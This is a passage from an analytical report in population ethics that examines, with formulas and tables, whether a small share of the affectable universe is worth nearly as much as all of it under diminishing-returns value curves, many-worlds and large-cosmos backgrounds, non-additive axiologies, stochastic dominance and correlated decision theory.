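The table applies the same curve, v(x) = 1 − 10^(−100x), to everything in the affectable universe, whoever is responsible for it. It assumes throughout that our own one per cent is flawless and that good and bad things count equally.

| The other 99% | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All in use, two-thirds as well as ours, no bads | 0.67 | practically 1 | practically 1 |
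| Nine-tenths as good as ours, one-tenth equally bad | 0.80 | practically 0 | practically 1 |
| Barren, except that 1% of it is bad | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Barren, except that 2% of it is bad | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.90 |

With separate aggregation, a small share is enough only if the rest of the universe is empty or almost free of suffering. Happiness elsewhere does not help (third row), because the value of goods has already reached its ceiling while the badness of suffering can still grow much larger. With the lower ceiling, which puts a common-sense utopia halfway to the best future, one bad star system anywhere in the affectable universe would cancel out the utopia's value.

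With joint aggregation, the rest of the universe can contain a great deal of suffering, so long as it contains at least as much good. Without that good, suffering as large as the happiness in our small share is enough to bring the total to zero. If bads weigh five times as much as goods, this happens when only 0.2 per cent of an otherwise barren remainder is bad.

For a total utilitarian, a small share of the universe isn't nearly as good as all of it if the rest is empty or merely harmless. Leaving the rest to others loses little value only if they use nearly all of it nearly as well as we would, and in that case most of the value comes from their share.

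## Why would the existence of many other worlds bring proportional value back?

A great deal of good probably exists outside the affectable universe, but the comparison of curves started counting at zero, as though there were none. A total utilitarian can ignore this outside good, because other people's happiness doesn't change how much happiness we add. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom imagines that a hundred thousand other planets each had a holocaust. Ours would be a tiny fraction of the total, but it would still have destroyed millions of lives.

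Someone who believes in diminishing returns can't ignore other worlds so easily, because the value she places on adding more depends on how much already exists. She might care more about saving eight billion people if they were the last than if there were countless others. If there are countless inhabited worlds, we are already past the steep start of the curve, which made a small share look so good. The part we can still affect might be so nearly straight that she should value galaxies in proportion to their number, just as a total utilitarian does.

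### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, put this argument forward in an online discussion. He states it for whatever a person ultimately values, with "happy humans" as his stand-in. It has four premises:

- *Smooth, rising returns.* More good lives are always better. Each may add less than the last, as on a logarithm, and Hubinger thinks this is likely. But the curve is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope at every point and no corners.
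- *A vast multiverse.* Our universe is one of an enormous number of worlds.
- *A tiny part.* The number of good lives in all those worlds is gigantic, and hardly any of it depends on what happens here.
- *Local straightness.* Over a short enough stretch, any differentiable curve is nearly a straight line.

Whatever we do therefore changes the total so little that the curve is practically straight over that range. It still slopes upwards, because more good lives are always better. Hubinger concludes that, for our purposes, value is proportional to the number of good lives in our universe.

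He says this isn't an argument for linear returns to money. Extending it from good lives to galaxies requires the further claim, which total utilitarians also need, that twice the resources can support twice as many good lives.

For the second premise, Hubinger relies on the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the wavefunction. He calls it "settled science", but physicists who accept the same equations still dispute whether the other branches exist. He adds that any sufficiently big multiverse would do, and that he uses this one only because he thinks we can be sure of it.

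### A version that needs only a large cosmos

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the same conclusion without quantum mechanics. They consider whether a ceiling on value would make a near-best future easy to achieve, and they think the most natural ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe. On leading cosmological theories, the part we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which could even be infinite. If so, there are very probably vast numbers of alien civilisations, and a civilisation from Earth makes only a tiny difference to the total value. Concave functions are approximately linear for small changes, so Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that value is linear in our resources for all practical purposes.

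Their physics is less controversial than Hubinger's. A footnote in MacAskill's series cites the map of the universe by Gott and colleagues and Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003) in support. But the value of a larger universe also depends on how often life arises and how well it goes, and nobody has good evidence about either.

The argument doesn't require a large share of other galaxies to be full of good lives. By Ord's figures, the affectable universe holds fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies astronomers can observe, so there are at least nineteen times as many that we can see but never reach. If one in nineteen of those comes to be full of good lives, they will contain as much good as we could ever create. If only one galaxy in a million does, the same amount of good requires a region with a million times the volume of the affectable universe, but only a hundred times its radius.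 Anyone who thinks space is infinite, or very much larger than what we see, should not find that demanding.

### What a small share is worth against a background

The *background value*, *B*, is the good that exists whatever we do. Let *R* be the good we could create with the whole affectable universe, measured in the same units, so that *B* = *R* means that there is as much good elsewhere as we could ever make. If we go extinct, the value of everything is V(B). If we use a share *s*, it is V(B + sR), and if we use the whole, it is V(B + R). On the scale where extinction scores 0 and the whole scores 1, the share is therefore worth

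[V(B + sR) − V(B)] / [V(B + R) − V(B)]

This formula, and the tables and worked figures in the rest of the section, are this report's own.

If value is logarithmic, V(x) = ln x, and *B* equals *R*, a one per cent share is worth ln(1.01)/ln(2), or 1.4 per cent of the whole, compared with 91 per cent without any background. Even if *B* is only about a ten-thousandth of *R*, the good in two million well-used galaxies, the share is worth just half of the whole. For it to be worth 90 per cent, all the good outside our control would have to be no more than could exist around roughly twenty stars.

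The table gives the value of a one per cent share on four curves. The constant *K* determines how soon a bounded curve flattens. In each bounded column, *K* is chosen so that the share is worth 90 per cent of the whole when there is no background. The logarithm in the top row is ln(1 + resources), with resources measured in stars.

| Background value | Logarithm | Square root | x/(x + K) | 1 − e^(−x/K) |
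|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| R/10,000 | 50% | 9.1% | 89% | 90% |
| R/100 | 15% | 4.6% | 48% | 90% |
| R | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 90% |
| 100R | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90% |

On the first three curves, the argument works as Hubinger, and Moorhouse and MacAskill, expect. Someone who accepts the logarithm and a background of 100*R* should prefer a 2 per cent chance of the whole affectable universe, with extinction otherwise, to one per cent of it for certain, even though without the background she would think that one per cent nearly as good as everything. A large background also removes an awkward feature of the logarithm, which is that the value it gives common-sense utopia depends on whether one counts in stars or in people. With 100*R* of good already in existence, one star is worth about one part in 2×10²¹ of the whole in either unit.

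If suffering outweighs happiness elsewhere, the background is negative, but the argument can still hold. Suppose a single curve applies to the net total, with the shape x/(x + K) for positive totals and its mirror image for negative ones. The curve is then also nearly straight far below zero, and with a background of −100*R* the share is worth 0.99 per cent of the whole.

On the exponential curve, in the last column, nothing happens at all.

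### Small compared with what?

Adding other worlds moves the stretch we control further along the curve but leaves its length, *R*, unchanged. Whether the curve is straighter there depends on its shape. Any differentiable curve looks straight if one zooms in far enough, but that doesn't guarantee a straighter stretch here, because zooming in shrinks the stretch around a fixed point.

The relevant length is the curvature scale, over which the value of a further unit falls noticeably. To calculate it at a given background, divide the slope of the curve by the rate at which the slope is falling:

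L(B) = −V′(B)/V″(B)

If *R* is small compared with *L(B)*, a share is worth approximately

s × [1 + (1 − s) × R/(2L(B))]

The *s* in front is the proportional value, and the term in brackets corrects for the remaining curvature. To keep the correction below one per cent, the curvature scale has to be about fifty times everything we could reach. The next table shows how much background that takes, and includes x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10), the nearly straight function from Forethought's draft on the Saturation View.

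| Value function | Curvature scale at background B | Background at which a 1% share is worth 1.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2B | 25R |
| Logarithm | B | 50R |
| x/(x + K) | (B + K)/2 | 100R, less K |
| x/(1 + x^10)^(1/10) | about B/11, well past the bend | 550R |
| 1 − e^(−x/K) | K | none, unless K is already 50R |

Proportional value therefore returns only if what we can add is small compared with the curvature scale *at B*, not just compared with everything that exists. On the first four curves, that scale grows with the background, so a big enough multiverse makes value nearly proportional. On the exponential curve, the scale stays at *K*. Other worlds reduce the value of all our options by the same factor, which lowers the stakes but leaves the curve as bent as before.

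On some concave curves, other worlds bring the value of a small share closer to the value of the whole. One example is 1 − e^(−x/K − x²/(2K²)), whose curvature scale shrinks as the background grows. If *K* equals *R*, a one per cent share is worth 1.3 per cent of the whole with no background, 10 per cent with a background of 10*R*, and 64 per cent with a background of 100*R*. It would be an odd curve to believe in, but it is smooth and always rises, and Hubinger's argument requires only those two properties.

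The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the curvature scale grows with the amount of good that already exists. One reason for accepting it is that people who find diminishing returns natural often think in proportions. They see doubling the number of good lives as a big improvement however many there already are, which leads to a logarithm. Another reason is that the exponential curve can imply, as it did for the civilisation with ten stars, that even a small risk isn't worth taking for billions of galaxies.

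But the exponential is also attractive, because it is the only curve with diminishing returns that doesn't make our choices depend on how much value there was in ancient Egypt. Anyone who adopts it for that reason has a principled way to resist the argument that many other worlds bring proportional value back.

She can also argue in the opposite direction, starting from her judgement that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as anything we could achieve. That judgement was about the actual world, including any other worlds it contains. If she is sure of it, and sure that the background is vast, she should conclude that the curve isn't a logarithm. Hubinger could reply that she was picturing the utopia as the only good thing in existence. That is probably right, and she can test it by supposing that a trillion similar utopias lie beyond the horizon. If she still holds the judgement, it probably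 never concerned the total amount of good in existence, and she may care about something closer to how well our own civilisation uses its opportunities.

The many-worlds interpretation could give Hubinger proportional value even on an exponential curve. Each branch has a weight, and the weights of all the branches add up to 1. Suppose the curve applies to the weighted total. That total stays at an ordinary size, as an average does, and our contribution to it shrinks until it covers only a short, nearly straight stretch of the curve. If the branches containing our civilisation have a combined weight of 10⁻¹⁵, using all 20 billion galaxies adds the equivalent of 0.00002 of a galaxy to the total. Even if the curve has a scale of one galaxy, one per cent of the universe is then worth almost exactly one per cent as much as all of it. This assumes that *K* is an amount of weighted good, and that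 choices in other branches don't follow ours. The argument doesn't help Moorhouse and MacAskill, because distant regions of space have no such weights and their value adds up.

### A straight line that is almost flat

Even where the argument succeeds, it makes value proportional to our resources again but leaves much less value at stake. With x/(x + K) and a background of a million times *R*, value is almost perfectly proportional to our resources. But using the whole affectable universe would raise the value of everything by only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the distance from zero to the ceiling, whereas with no background it would take us nearly all the way there. On the exponential curve, a background of just *R* divides the stakes by 10¹⁰⁰. As Tarsney and Thomas (2024) note, on views that don't simply add up value, even a vast addition need not make a big difference to the world.

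Dividing the value of every option by the same number doesn't change their ranking, so it makes no difference to someone who is choosing between gambles over galaxies and cares about nothing else. But suppose someone also thinks it wrong to break promises, or cares about the people alive today for their own sake, and that these reasons don't weaken as the cosmos gets bigger. The galaxies might outweigh these reasons if there were nothing beyond our world, but probably won't if there are many other worlds. She would then agree with a total utilitarian about how to choose between a sure galaxy and a chance of many, but disagree about whether anyone should sacrifice much to get either.

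A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked what motivates a hard ceiling on value when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. The choice affects how quickly the stakes shrink as the background grows, because a concave curve with a ceiling has to flatten faster than a logarithm. Compared with no background, a background of a million times *R* makes the stakes about 50 million times smaller on the logarithm and about 10¹⁵ times smaller on x/(x + K). Both curves are practically straight at that point, so a ceiling alone doesn't make a small share enough.

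The first premise also leaves out curves with corners. Someone might think that value rises steadily until there are a certain number of good lives and then stops rising. The corner is unlikely to fall within the short stretch that we control. But if it comes anywhere before *B*, the curve is flat where we are, and one per cent of the universe, all of it and extinction are equally good. Hubinger rules this out by assuming that more good lives are always better. Under that assumption, the slope of a steeply bounded curve is always above zero, but it can still be arbitrarily close to zero.

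### If variety matters

Hubinger cares about the diversity of human experience across the whole multiverse, and doesn't think that happy lives are interchangeable. He argued that valuing diversity, if anything, makes returns in our universe increase rather than diminish, because it is easier to keep lives different from one another if they are all in one place. Wei Dai, who had raised the objection from copies, replied that someone might care about diversity within our own branch. Each newly settled galaxy would then be more likely than the last to repeat experiences that the branch already contains. Hubinger thought it silly to care about branches in that way.

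He has a point about concentration. If there are a number of equally valuable types of life, a single civilisation with room for exactly that many lives can keep a catalogue and create each type once. A hundred isolated civilisations, each with room for a hundredth as many lives, can't coordinate. If they choose at random, they will produce about 63 per cent of the types between them, but if they all have the same tastes and the same plan, they will produce one per cent.

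But that compares one large civilisation with many small ones. To find what a small share is worth, we have to hold the other worlds fixed and compare a small civilisation here with a large one here. Our catalogue lists only what we have created, so we can't use it to find out what is missing elsewhere. If a tenth of all types are missing from other worlds, and we don't know which, then about a tenth of the types we create will be new to the multiverse, whether we create a few or a great many. Returns are then proportional rather than increasing. They could increase if similar civilisations all begin with the same obvious kinds of life, because our first galaxies would then contain types that already exist elsewhere, and only later ones would add new types. Returns would diminish again once we had created every type. If the affectable universe has room for 1,000 lives of every type, we would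 reach that point after using a thousandth of it.

The Saturation View applies its curve to each type of experience separately, so the effect of other worlds depends on how much they contain of each type, not on how much good they contain overall. Suppose the affectable universe can hold 1,000 lives of every type, the types don't affect one another, and the value of *x* lives of one type is x/(x + 1). With no background, one per cent of the universe is worth 91 per cent of the whole. If other worlds already contain 1,000 lives of every type, one per cent of the universe adds 2 per cent of the value that the whole would add.

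Suppose that other worlds contain 1,000 lives of each of 99 types in every hundred, and none of the remaining type. The share is then worth 87 per cent of the whole, though one might expect it to be worth only slightly more than 2 per cent. Nearly all the value we can still add comes from the missing types, and lives of those types add as much value as they would if we were alone. So anyone who accepts the Saturation View can't infer proportional returns from the size of the multiverse. She has to believe that almost no type of life is missing from it.

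The multiverse may already contain almost every kind of life, a possibility Forethought's draft allows for an infinite universe. Hubinger's branches make this more likely, since many of them contain civilisations that started from the same Earth. If so, concentrating lives in one place adds no variety either, and his reply to Dai is much weaker. The reply works only if the multiverse is large enough to make value roughly proportional to resources but small enough to lack some kinds of life.

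Whether proportional value returns also depends on the shape of the saturation curve. The draft's conditions allow the value of each type to follow an exponential curve, 1 − e^(−x). With that curve, one per cent of the universe is worth practically as much as all of it, however many similar lives exist elsewhere, provided the number elsewhere is the same for each type.

### Worlds that exist and worlds that might

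Only worlds that exist contribute to the background, because a merely possible world contains no one whose happiness could put us further along the curve. Dai gave an example in which it's easy to feel about an existing world as if it were merely possible. He would be much less sad if one of two identical Earths in our galaxy were about to disintegrate than if someone were about to flip a quantum coin and disintegrate the only Earth on heads. On the many-worlds interpretation, the coin flip also leaves an intact Earth, in another branch. Dai wasn't sure his intuition was correct, but someone who shares it is treating the other branch as a mere possibility, so she can't consistently count the happiness there as part of the background.

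(The philosopher David Lewis held that every possible world exists, just as ours does. On his view, nothing is merely possible and all worlds would count. Few philosophers have followed him.)

Other worlds that might not exist still matter, but they are weighted by their probability. Because value is defined by gambles, we have to work out the value of each possible outcome before taking the average. Suppose there is a fifty-fifty chance that other worlds contain 100*R* of good, and otherwise they contain nothing. Using the whole affectable universe adds 0.01 to the logarithm if the other worlds exist, and 49 if they don't. The second possibility accounts for practically all of the average, so a one per cent share is worth 91 per cent of the whole, just as if we knew that we were alone. It would be a mistake to average the amounts of good first, which would give a background of 50*R* and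 make the same share worth only 1.01 per cent of the whole.

Uncertainty about whether other worlds exist is a serious problem for the many-worlds argument. Someone might be 99 per cent confident that they contain a million times *R*, and think there is a one per cent chance that they contain nothing. If value is logarithmic, a one per cent share is still worth 91 per cent of the whole to her. She has to put the chance that other worlds contain nothing below about one in 50 million for the large cosmos to account for even half of the stakes. A larger background requires her to be more certain that it exists. If it is a billion times *R*, she has to put the chance that there is nothing there below one in 50 billion.

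Someone replying to Hubinger made the related point that, with diminishing returns, we shouldn't always care most about the hypotheses under which we can affect the most beings when we decide what to bet on. Affecting fewer beings could matter more if there are fewer in total.

A defender of the argument can object that it is unreasonable to let a one-in-a-million hypothesis decide everything. Most people who believe in diminishing returns would sympathise, since many of them adopted the view to stop long shots from dominating their choices. But diminishing returns can't justify ignoring this long shot, whether value grows logarithmically or has a ceiling, because they are what give it so much weight. Believers would need a separate rule for disregarding small probabilities, and that rule wouldn't help someone who puts the chance that we are alone at one in ten.

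## Do average and other non-additive views come to the same result?

The curves considered so far all apply to the total amount of good. Many people who reject total utilitarianism don't care about the total at all. Average utilitarians think that one outcome is better than another if the people in it are better off on average. If our descendants were the only people who ever lived, an average utilitarian would see no point in filling a second galaxy with lives exactly as good as those in the first, because the average would stay the same. She looks like a natural ally of anyone who thinks a small share is enough. But Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that average utilitarianism and many related views behave almost like total utilitarianism when enough other people exist. (They credit Carl Shulman with sketching the idea in a 2014 blog post.)

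### Averages in a crowded universe

Suppose *N* people with an average wellbeing of *a* exist whatever we do. Adding *n* people with a wellbeing of *w* changes the average by

n(w − a)/(N + n)

If ten people have a welfare of 50, adding ten people at 80 raises the average by 15, and adding twenty raises it by only 20. If a thousand people have a welfare of 50, adding ten at 80 raises the average by 0.30, and adding twenty raises it by 0.59, almost twice as much.

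This is the bounded curve x/(x + K) again, with *N* in place of *K*. In the last section, other worlds moved us along a curve whose shape was already fixed, but here the number of other people determines how soon the curve bends. An average utilitarian therefore doesn't need to assume separately that the curvature scale grows with the background, because her view implies it.

Let *b* be the number of other people divided by the number the whole affectable universe could hold. A share *s* is then worth s(1 + b)/(s + b) of the whole. The difference *w* − *a* cancels out, so this fraction doesn't depend on how much better off we are than everyone else, as long as we are better off.

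The table assumes that each star supports a hundred billion people at a time for a billion years and that each person lives for a century, which makes 10¹⁸ lives per star. The animal figures are Tarsney and Thomas's low estimates for Earth's past.

| Who else exists | One star | One galaxy | 1% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past mammals (6.6×10¹⁷) | 60% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
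| Past vertebrates (5×10²⁰) | 0.2% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| As many people as we could ever create | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% |
| 153 times as many | 1 in 2×10²¹ | 1 in 20 billion | 1.01% |

In the first two rows, whether common-sense utopia is nearly enough depends on whether fish count. A galaxy is enough either way. Value becomes proportional again only if the background is large compared with everything we could create, and Earth's past is far too small for that.

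All this assumes that our descendants would be better off than the background average. If average welfare in the rest of the universe is 50 and theirs would be 40, every galaxy they settle makes things worse. Settling one per cent of the universe then does about one per cent as much harm as settling all of it, and the best share is zero.

Tarsney and Thomas guess that if the background consists mainly of small animals that die young, its average is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, they think the average could be very high, very low or anything in between. A background large enough to make value proportional to resources would most likely consist of advanced civilisations. So an average utilitarian who is confident that value is proportional to resources should be much less confident that more resources are better.

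### What the theorems cover

Tarsney and Thomas call a view *additive* if it gives each life a number that depends only on how well that life goes, and ranks outcomes by the sum of these numbers. Total utilitarianism is additive, and the number is the person's wellbeing. *Critical-level utilitarianism* subtracts a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding, so a new life improves the outcome only if its wellbeing is above that amount. *Prioritarianism* gives more weight to gains in wellbeing for people who are worse off. Average utilitarianism is non-additive because a life's contribution depends on how well other lives go.

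A non-additive view converges *ordinally* with an additive one if, for any two populations we might add, the two views rank them the same way once the background population is large enough. To agree about gambles, the views must also converge *cardinally*, which means they come to agree about how large one difference in value is compared with another. Tarsney and Thomas prove both kinds of convergence for most of the views they study.

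| Non-additive view | What it converges with |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the critical level |
| Variable-value theories, such as Hurka's | The same |
| Total or average wellbeing, less a penalty for inequality | An additive view, usually prioritarian |
| Less weight for the better off, but never below some minimum | Total utilitarianism |
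| Less weight for the better off, falling geometrically to zero | No additive view on which benefiting people is always better |

The theorems assume a finite number of individuals. The theorems about inequality also require the measure of inequality to vary smoothly with the proportion of people at each level of wellbeing. The result for weights with a minimum applies only if nobody we add is worse off than the worst-off person in the background.

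For average utilitarianism, Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how large the background has to be for the rankings to agree. Let *X* be the population that the critical-level view prefers and *Y* the other, with |X| and |Y| people and critical-level values V(X) and V(Y). Average utilitarianism also prefers *X* if the background has more than

[|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)]

individuals. Take the earlier example of ten billion people at 100 and 100 trillion people at 0.1. On their own, the ten billion have the far higher average. If the background average is zero, though, the formula says that adding the 100 trillion is better once the background exceeds about 11 trillion. Past mammals alone outnumber that by tens of thousands to one. So a person who became an average utilitarian to escape the Repugnant Conclusion may still have to accept it as a claim about which people to add.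 Tarsney and Thomas call this *Repugnant Addition* and find it nearly as counterintuitive as the original.

But proportional value requires much more than agreement about rankings does. For one per cent of the universe to be worth only 1.01 per cent as much as the whole, the background population has to be about 99 times as large as any we could create.

Tarsney and Thomas give no general threshold for variable-value theories, because the function that multiplies the average can stay nearly straight up to any population size. Once it levels off, only changes in the average matter, so a share of the universe is worth the same as it is to an average utilitarian. This is true even if the function is exponential. An exponential function of *total* wellbeing behaves differently, so the theorems don't rule out using one to escape the many-worlds argument.

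Views that penalise inequality can change how much happiness counts relative to suffering. One of Tarsney and Thomas's examples starts from total wellbeing and subtracts a fraction of the average gap between any two people, multiplied by the number of people. Suppose that fraction is a quarter and everyone in a vast background population is at zero. A new life at 10 then adds only 5, because it also creates inequality, whereas a new life at −10 subtracts 15. If a civilisation's mix of good and bad lives stays the same, its value is still proportional to its resources. But if more than a quarter of its lives are at −10 and the rest are at 10, it makes the world worse, even if its total wellbeing is positive.

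The exception in the last row ranks people from worst off to best off and multiplies each successive person's wellbeing by a further factor β, slightly below 1. It is the mirror image of Sider's geometrism. Suppose that β is 0.99 and more than about 1,100 people already have a wellbeing of 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. If we add *n* equally well-off people, the change in value is proportional to 1 − βⁿ, whoever already exists. This levels off exponentially, on a scale of about 1/(1 − β) people. So value is never proportional to resources on this view, and unless β is extremely close to 1, one per cent of the universe does almost as much good or harm as all of it would. Tarsney and Thomas think the view's implications in large worlds are crazy.

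### Is the background large enough?

Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background population is much larger than the present human population. They multiply 10¹¹ wild mammals by a death rate of 10 per cent a year and by the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, which gives 6.6×10¹⁷ mammals. If each mammal counts for a fiftieth of a person, they are equivalent to about 10¹⁶ people. If mammals count in proportion to their lifespan and the number of neurons in their cortex, they are equivalent to about 10¹³, still a thousand times as many people as there are today.

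They are much less confident that the background exceeds everything we could create. Astronomers haven't detected positive curvature in space, which implies that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the part we can observe and so at least about 154 times as large as the part we can reach. If spacefaring civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of them should be out of our reach. But whether any such civilisations exist is speculative. And if the universe is infinite, it isn't clear that the background has an average.

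A background of intermediate size has a curious effect. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people alive today with a wellbeing of 1, and 10¹⁷ future people with a wellbeing of 2 who will exist only if we avoid a catastrophe that is as likely as not. They calculate how much wellbeing each living person should be willing to give up to make the catastrophe slightly less likely. If the background average is zero, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth the following sacrifices to an average utilitarian:

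- With no background, about two billionths of a unit each.
- With a background of 10¹³, about four millionths of a unit.
- With a background of 10²⁰, about 0.02 units, or 2 per cent of everyone's wellbeing, just as on the additive view.

Survival is two thousand times as important with the middle background as with no background, but making the future population ten times larger would hardly change that figure. An average utilitarian who believes that nobody lives beyond Earth and that Earth's past animals count should therefore care a great deal about whether humanity survives, but very little about whether it settles one per cent of the universe or all of it.

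She could try to avoid dependence on distant populations by counting only people in her causal future, meaning those she could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this can make two people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Ann chooses first, between creating one person at welfare 0 who will be gone before Bob chooses and one at −1 who will still be around. Bob then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob no longer counts that person and creates the one at 6, for an average of 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the person at −1, Bob gets a higher average by creating the three at 5, and Ann's average is 3.5. So Ann creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

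Average utilitarians can also be manipulated. In another example from Tarsney and Thomas, total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. Average utilitarians in the Milky Way then have to act as if they were total utilitarians.

Uncertainty is a more serious problem for the claim about shares. Convergence settles a choice between gambles only if a large enough background is certain to exist, and Tarsney and Thomas leave uncertainty about the background to future research. Suppose an average utilitarian is 99 per cent sure that there are 153 times as many people elsewhere as we could create, and thinks there is a one per cent chance that the only other people are those in Earth's past. If the background average is the same in both cases, one per cent of the universe is worth 61 per cent as much to her as all of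 it, because, as with the logarithm, most of the value at stake comes from the unlikely case in which we are alone.

### When nobody knows how much good there is

Uncertainty about the background can also have the opposite effect. The working paper *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) considers people who rank sure outcomes by the total amount of good but may dislike risk to any degree, as people with bounded curves do. Its argument needs only one principle about gambles, which almost every decision theorist accepts. The principle is that one should never choose a *stochastically dominated* gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of goodness, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely.

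Tarsney's illustration is Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 years and otherwise nothing. Neither option dominates, because the sure thing is more likely to give him at least 100 years and the gamble is more likely to give him at least 1,500. Now add a box that will later give him a random number of further years, happy or unhappy. The number has a *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-like shape with very fat tails, and is equally likely to fall inside or outside the range from −10,000 to 10,000. Counting unhappy years as negative, his chances of reaching three different totals are:

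| Total at least | Sure 100 years | 10% chance of 1,500 years |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | 75.16% | 75.22% |
| 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| 1,500 | 45.57% | 45.73% |

The gamble is now slightly more likely to reach any total Methuselah might care about, so he has no reason left to prefer the sure thing. Tarsney argues that, for a total utilitarian, the unknown amount of welfare in the rest of the universe has the same effect as the box.

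The same reasoning applies to shares. What we add lifts the universe past a given level of goodness only if the background falls short of that level by no more than the amount we add. If the background is about as likely to fall in one range of values as in any other of the same size, adding a hundred times as much good is about a hundred times as likely to lift the universe past the level. A 2 per cent chance of getting the whole affectable universe is then about twice as likely to do this as a certainty of getting one per cent of it, whatever the level.

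How close this comes to proportional value depends on how widely our uncertainty is spread. Let *R* again be the good we could create with the whole affectable universe. Suppose the probability density of the background falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak, dropping by 63 per cent over each distance ρ. A chance *p* of the whole then dominates a sure share *s* whenever *p* is at least

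(1 − e^(−sR/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−R/ρ))

This threshold is exactly what the share is worth on the exponential curve with a curvature scale of ρ. For a one per cent share, it is 1.6 per cent if ρ equals *R* and 1.01 per cent if ρ is 50*R*. The threshold applies to every value function on which more good is always better, provided its averages are finite. Even someone whose own curve makes one per cent of the universe worth 90 per cent of the whole has to take the lottery. The argument depends on her uncertainty, so it works even if the other worlds turn out to be empty.

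The exponential curve is not an exception this time. Its value falls rapidly as suffering outweighs happiness by more, so its averages are infinite if ρ is at least as large as the curve's scale. If the curve has a floor as well as a ceiling, the averages are finite and the dominance argument applies.

Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about total welfare should be this uncertain. The size of the universe has no known upper limit, and under a prior that some cosmologists favour, the probability density of a volume *V* falls only as V^(−5/3), much more slowly than an exponential. Average welfare could be either positive or negative. Anyone who gives any credence to a fat-tailed distribution also ends up with a fat-tailed distribution overall.

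But fat tails alone aren't enough for a conclusion about galaxies. Tarsney suggests that our uncertainty spans at least the value of a billion lives, and probably much more. A billion is enough for many ordinary choices, but the argument about shares requires a spread comparable to the value of everything our descendants could create. It also requires the probability distribution to be smooth. Suppose ρ is 50*R* with a peak at zero, but there is a separate chance that nothing else of value exists. If that chance is more than about one in 10,000, a 2 per cent chance of the whole no longer dominates a sure one per cent, because the sure share is much more likely to make an otherwise empty universe at least slightly good. Someone who is certain that the background isn't negative can resist the argument for a similar reason.

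Dominance also lets people turn down many long shots that are better on average. In one of Tarsney's examples, the background is 95 per cent likely to lie within 500 lives of zero, and an option has a 50 per cent chance of killing one person. If it might instead save two people, it is better on average than doing nothing when the chance of saving them is above 25 per cent, and it dominates doing nothing when that chance is above 25.2 per cent. If it might save 2,000, the thresholds are 0.025 per cent and 0.3 per cent, so the second is twelve times the first.

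Tarsney welcomes this leniency and proposes that *any* undominated option is rationally permissible. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value with dominance, and would use dominance only as a backup where expected values fail. The argument about shares doesn't depend on who is right, because it uses only the principle that we should avoid dominated options.

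This result depends on the background being independent of what we choose and of how our choice turns out. That independence is doubtful even under ordinary uncertainty about minds. If we don't know whether digital minds are conscious, we don't know how much good a galaxy full of them would contain, whether it is ours or somebody else's. The background is then large exactly when our own galaxies are worth most, so Tarsney's theorems no longer guarantee that the lottery dominates.

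## What if our choices are mirrored in other worlds?

The many-worlds argument assumes that we can change only a tiny part of everything that exists. Someone replying to Hubinger doubted this, because a multiverse large enough to make us insignificant is also large enough to contain many civilisations like ours that face the same choice and reason about it in the same way. If we settle for a small share, they probably do too. In a sense we would be choosing for all of them, and together they might control far more than a tiny part of everything.

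### Deciding for more than one world

Whether this mirroring matters depends on how an agent should take account of other agents' choices. Nothing we do can affect another branch of the wavefunction or a galaxy beyond our reach, so causal decision theory takes the choices made there as given. On that view, the many-worlds argument is unaffected.

Evidential decision theory also counts what our choice is evidence for. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson, 2022) uses the usual example, Newcomb's Problem. You can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. People who take only the opaque box win $990,000 on average, and people who take both win $11,000, so evidential decision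 theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the box.

A distant civilisation that reasons as we do is like the predictor's box, because our choice is evidence about its choice but doesn't affect it. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies this reasoning to a large universe, mainly to argue for cooperation between civilisations with different values. The objection to Hubinger depends only on the correlation between choices.

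*Updateless decision theory* gives a similar result in a different way. An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation she might face. She judges it by how things would go in all the worlds she might have been in, including those she has since learned she isn't in. If many civilisations choose policies by the same procedure, she has to evaluate "accept one per cent" as something they all do.

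Someone who leans towards causal decision theory may still have reason to care about these correlations. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure whether causal or evidential decision theory is right should hedge, and that this can mean following the evidential theory even if she thinks it less likely to be true. The stakes are much higher if her choice is also evidence of what many others will do.

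### How much would have to be correlated?

Hubinger accepted that this was the main way his argument could fail. He replied that the multiverse is too large, and the correlation between very different versions of Earth too weak, to change the conclusion.

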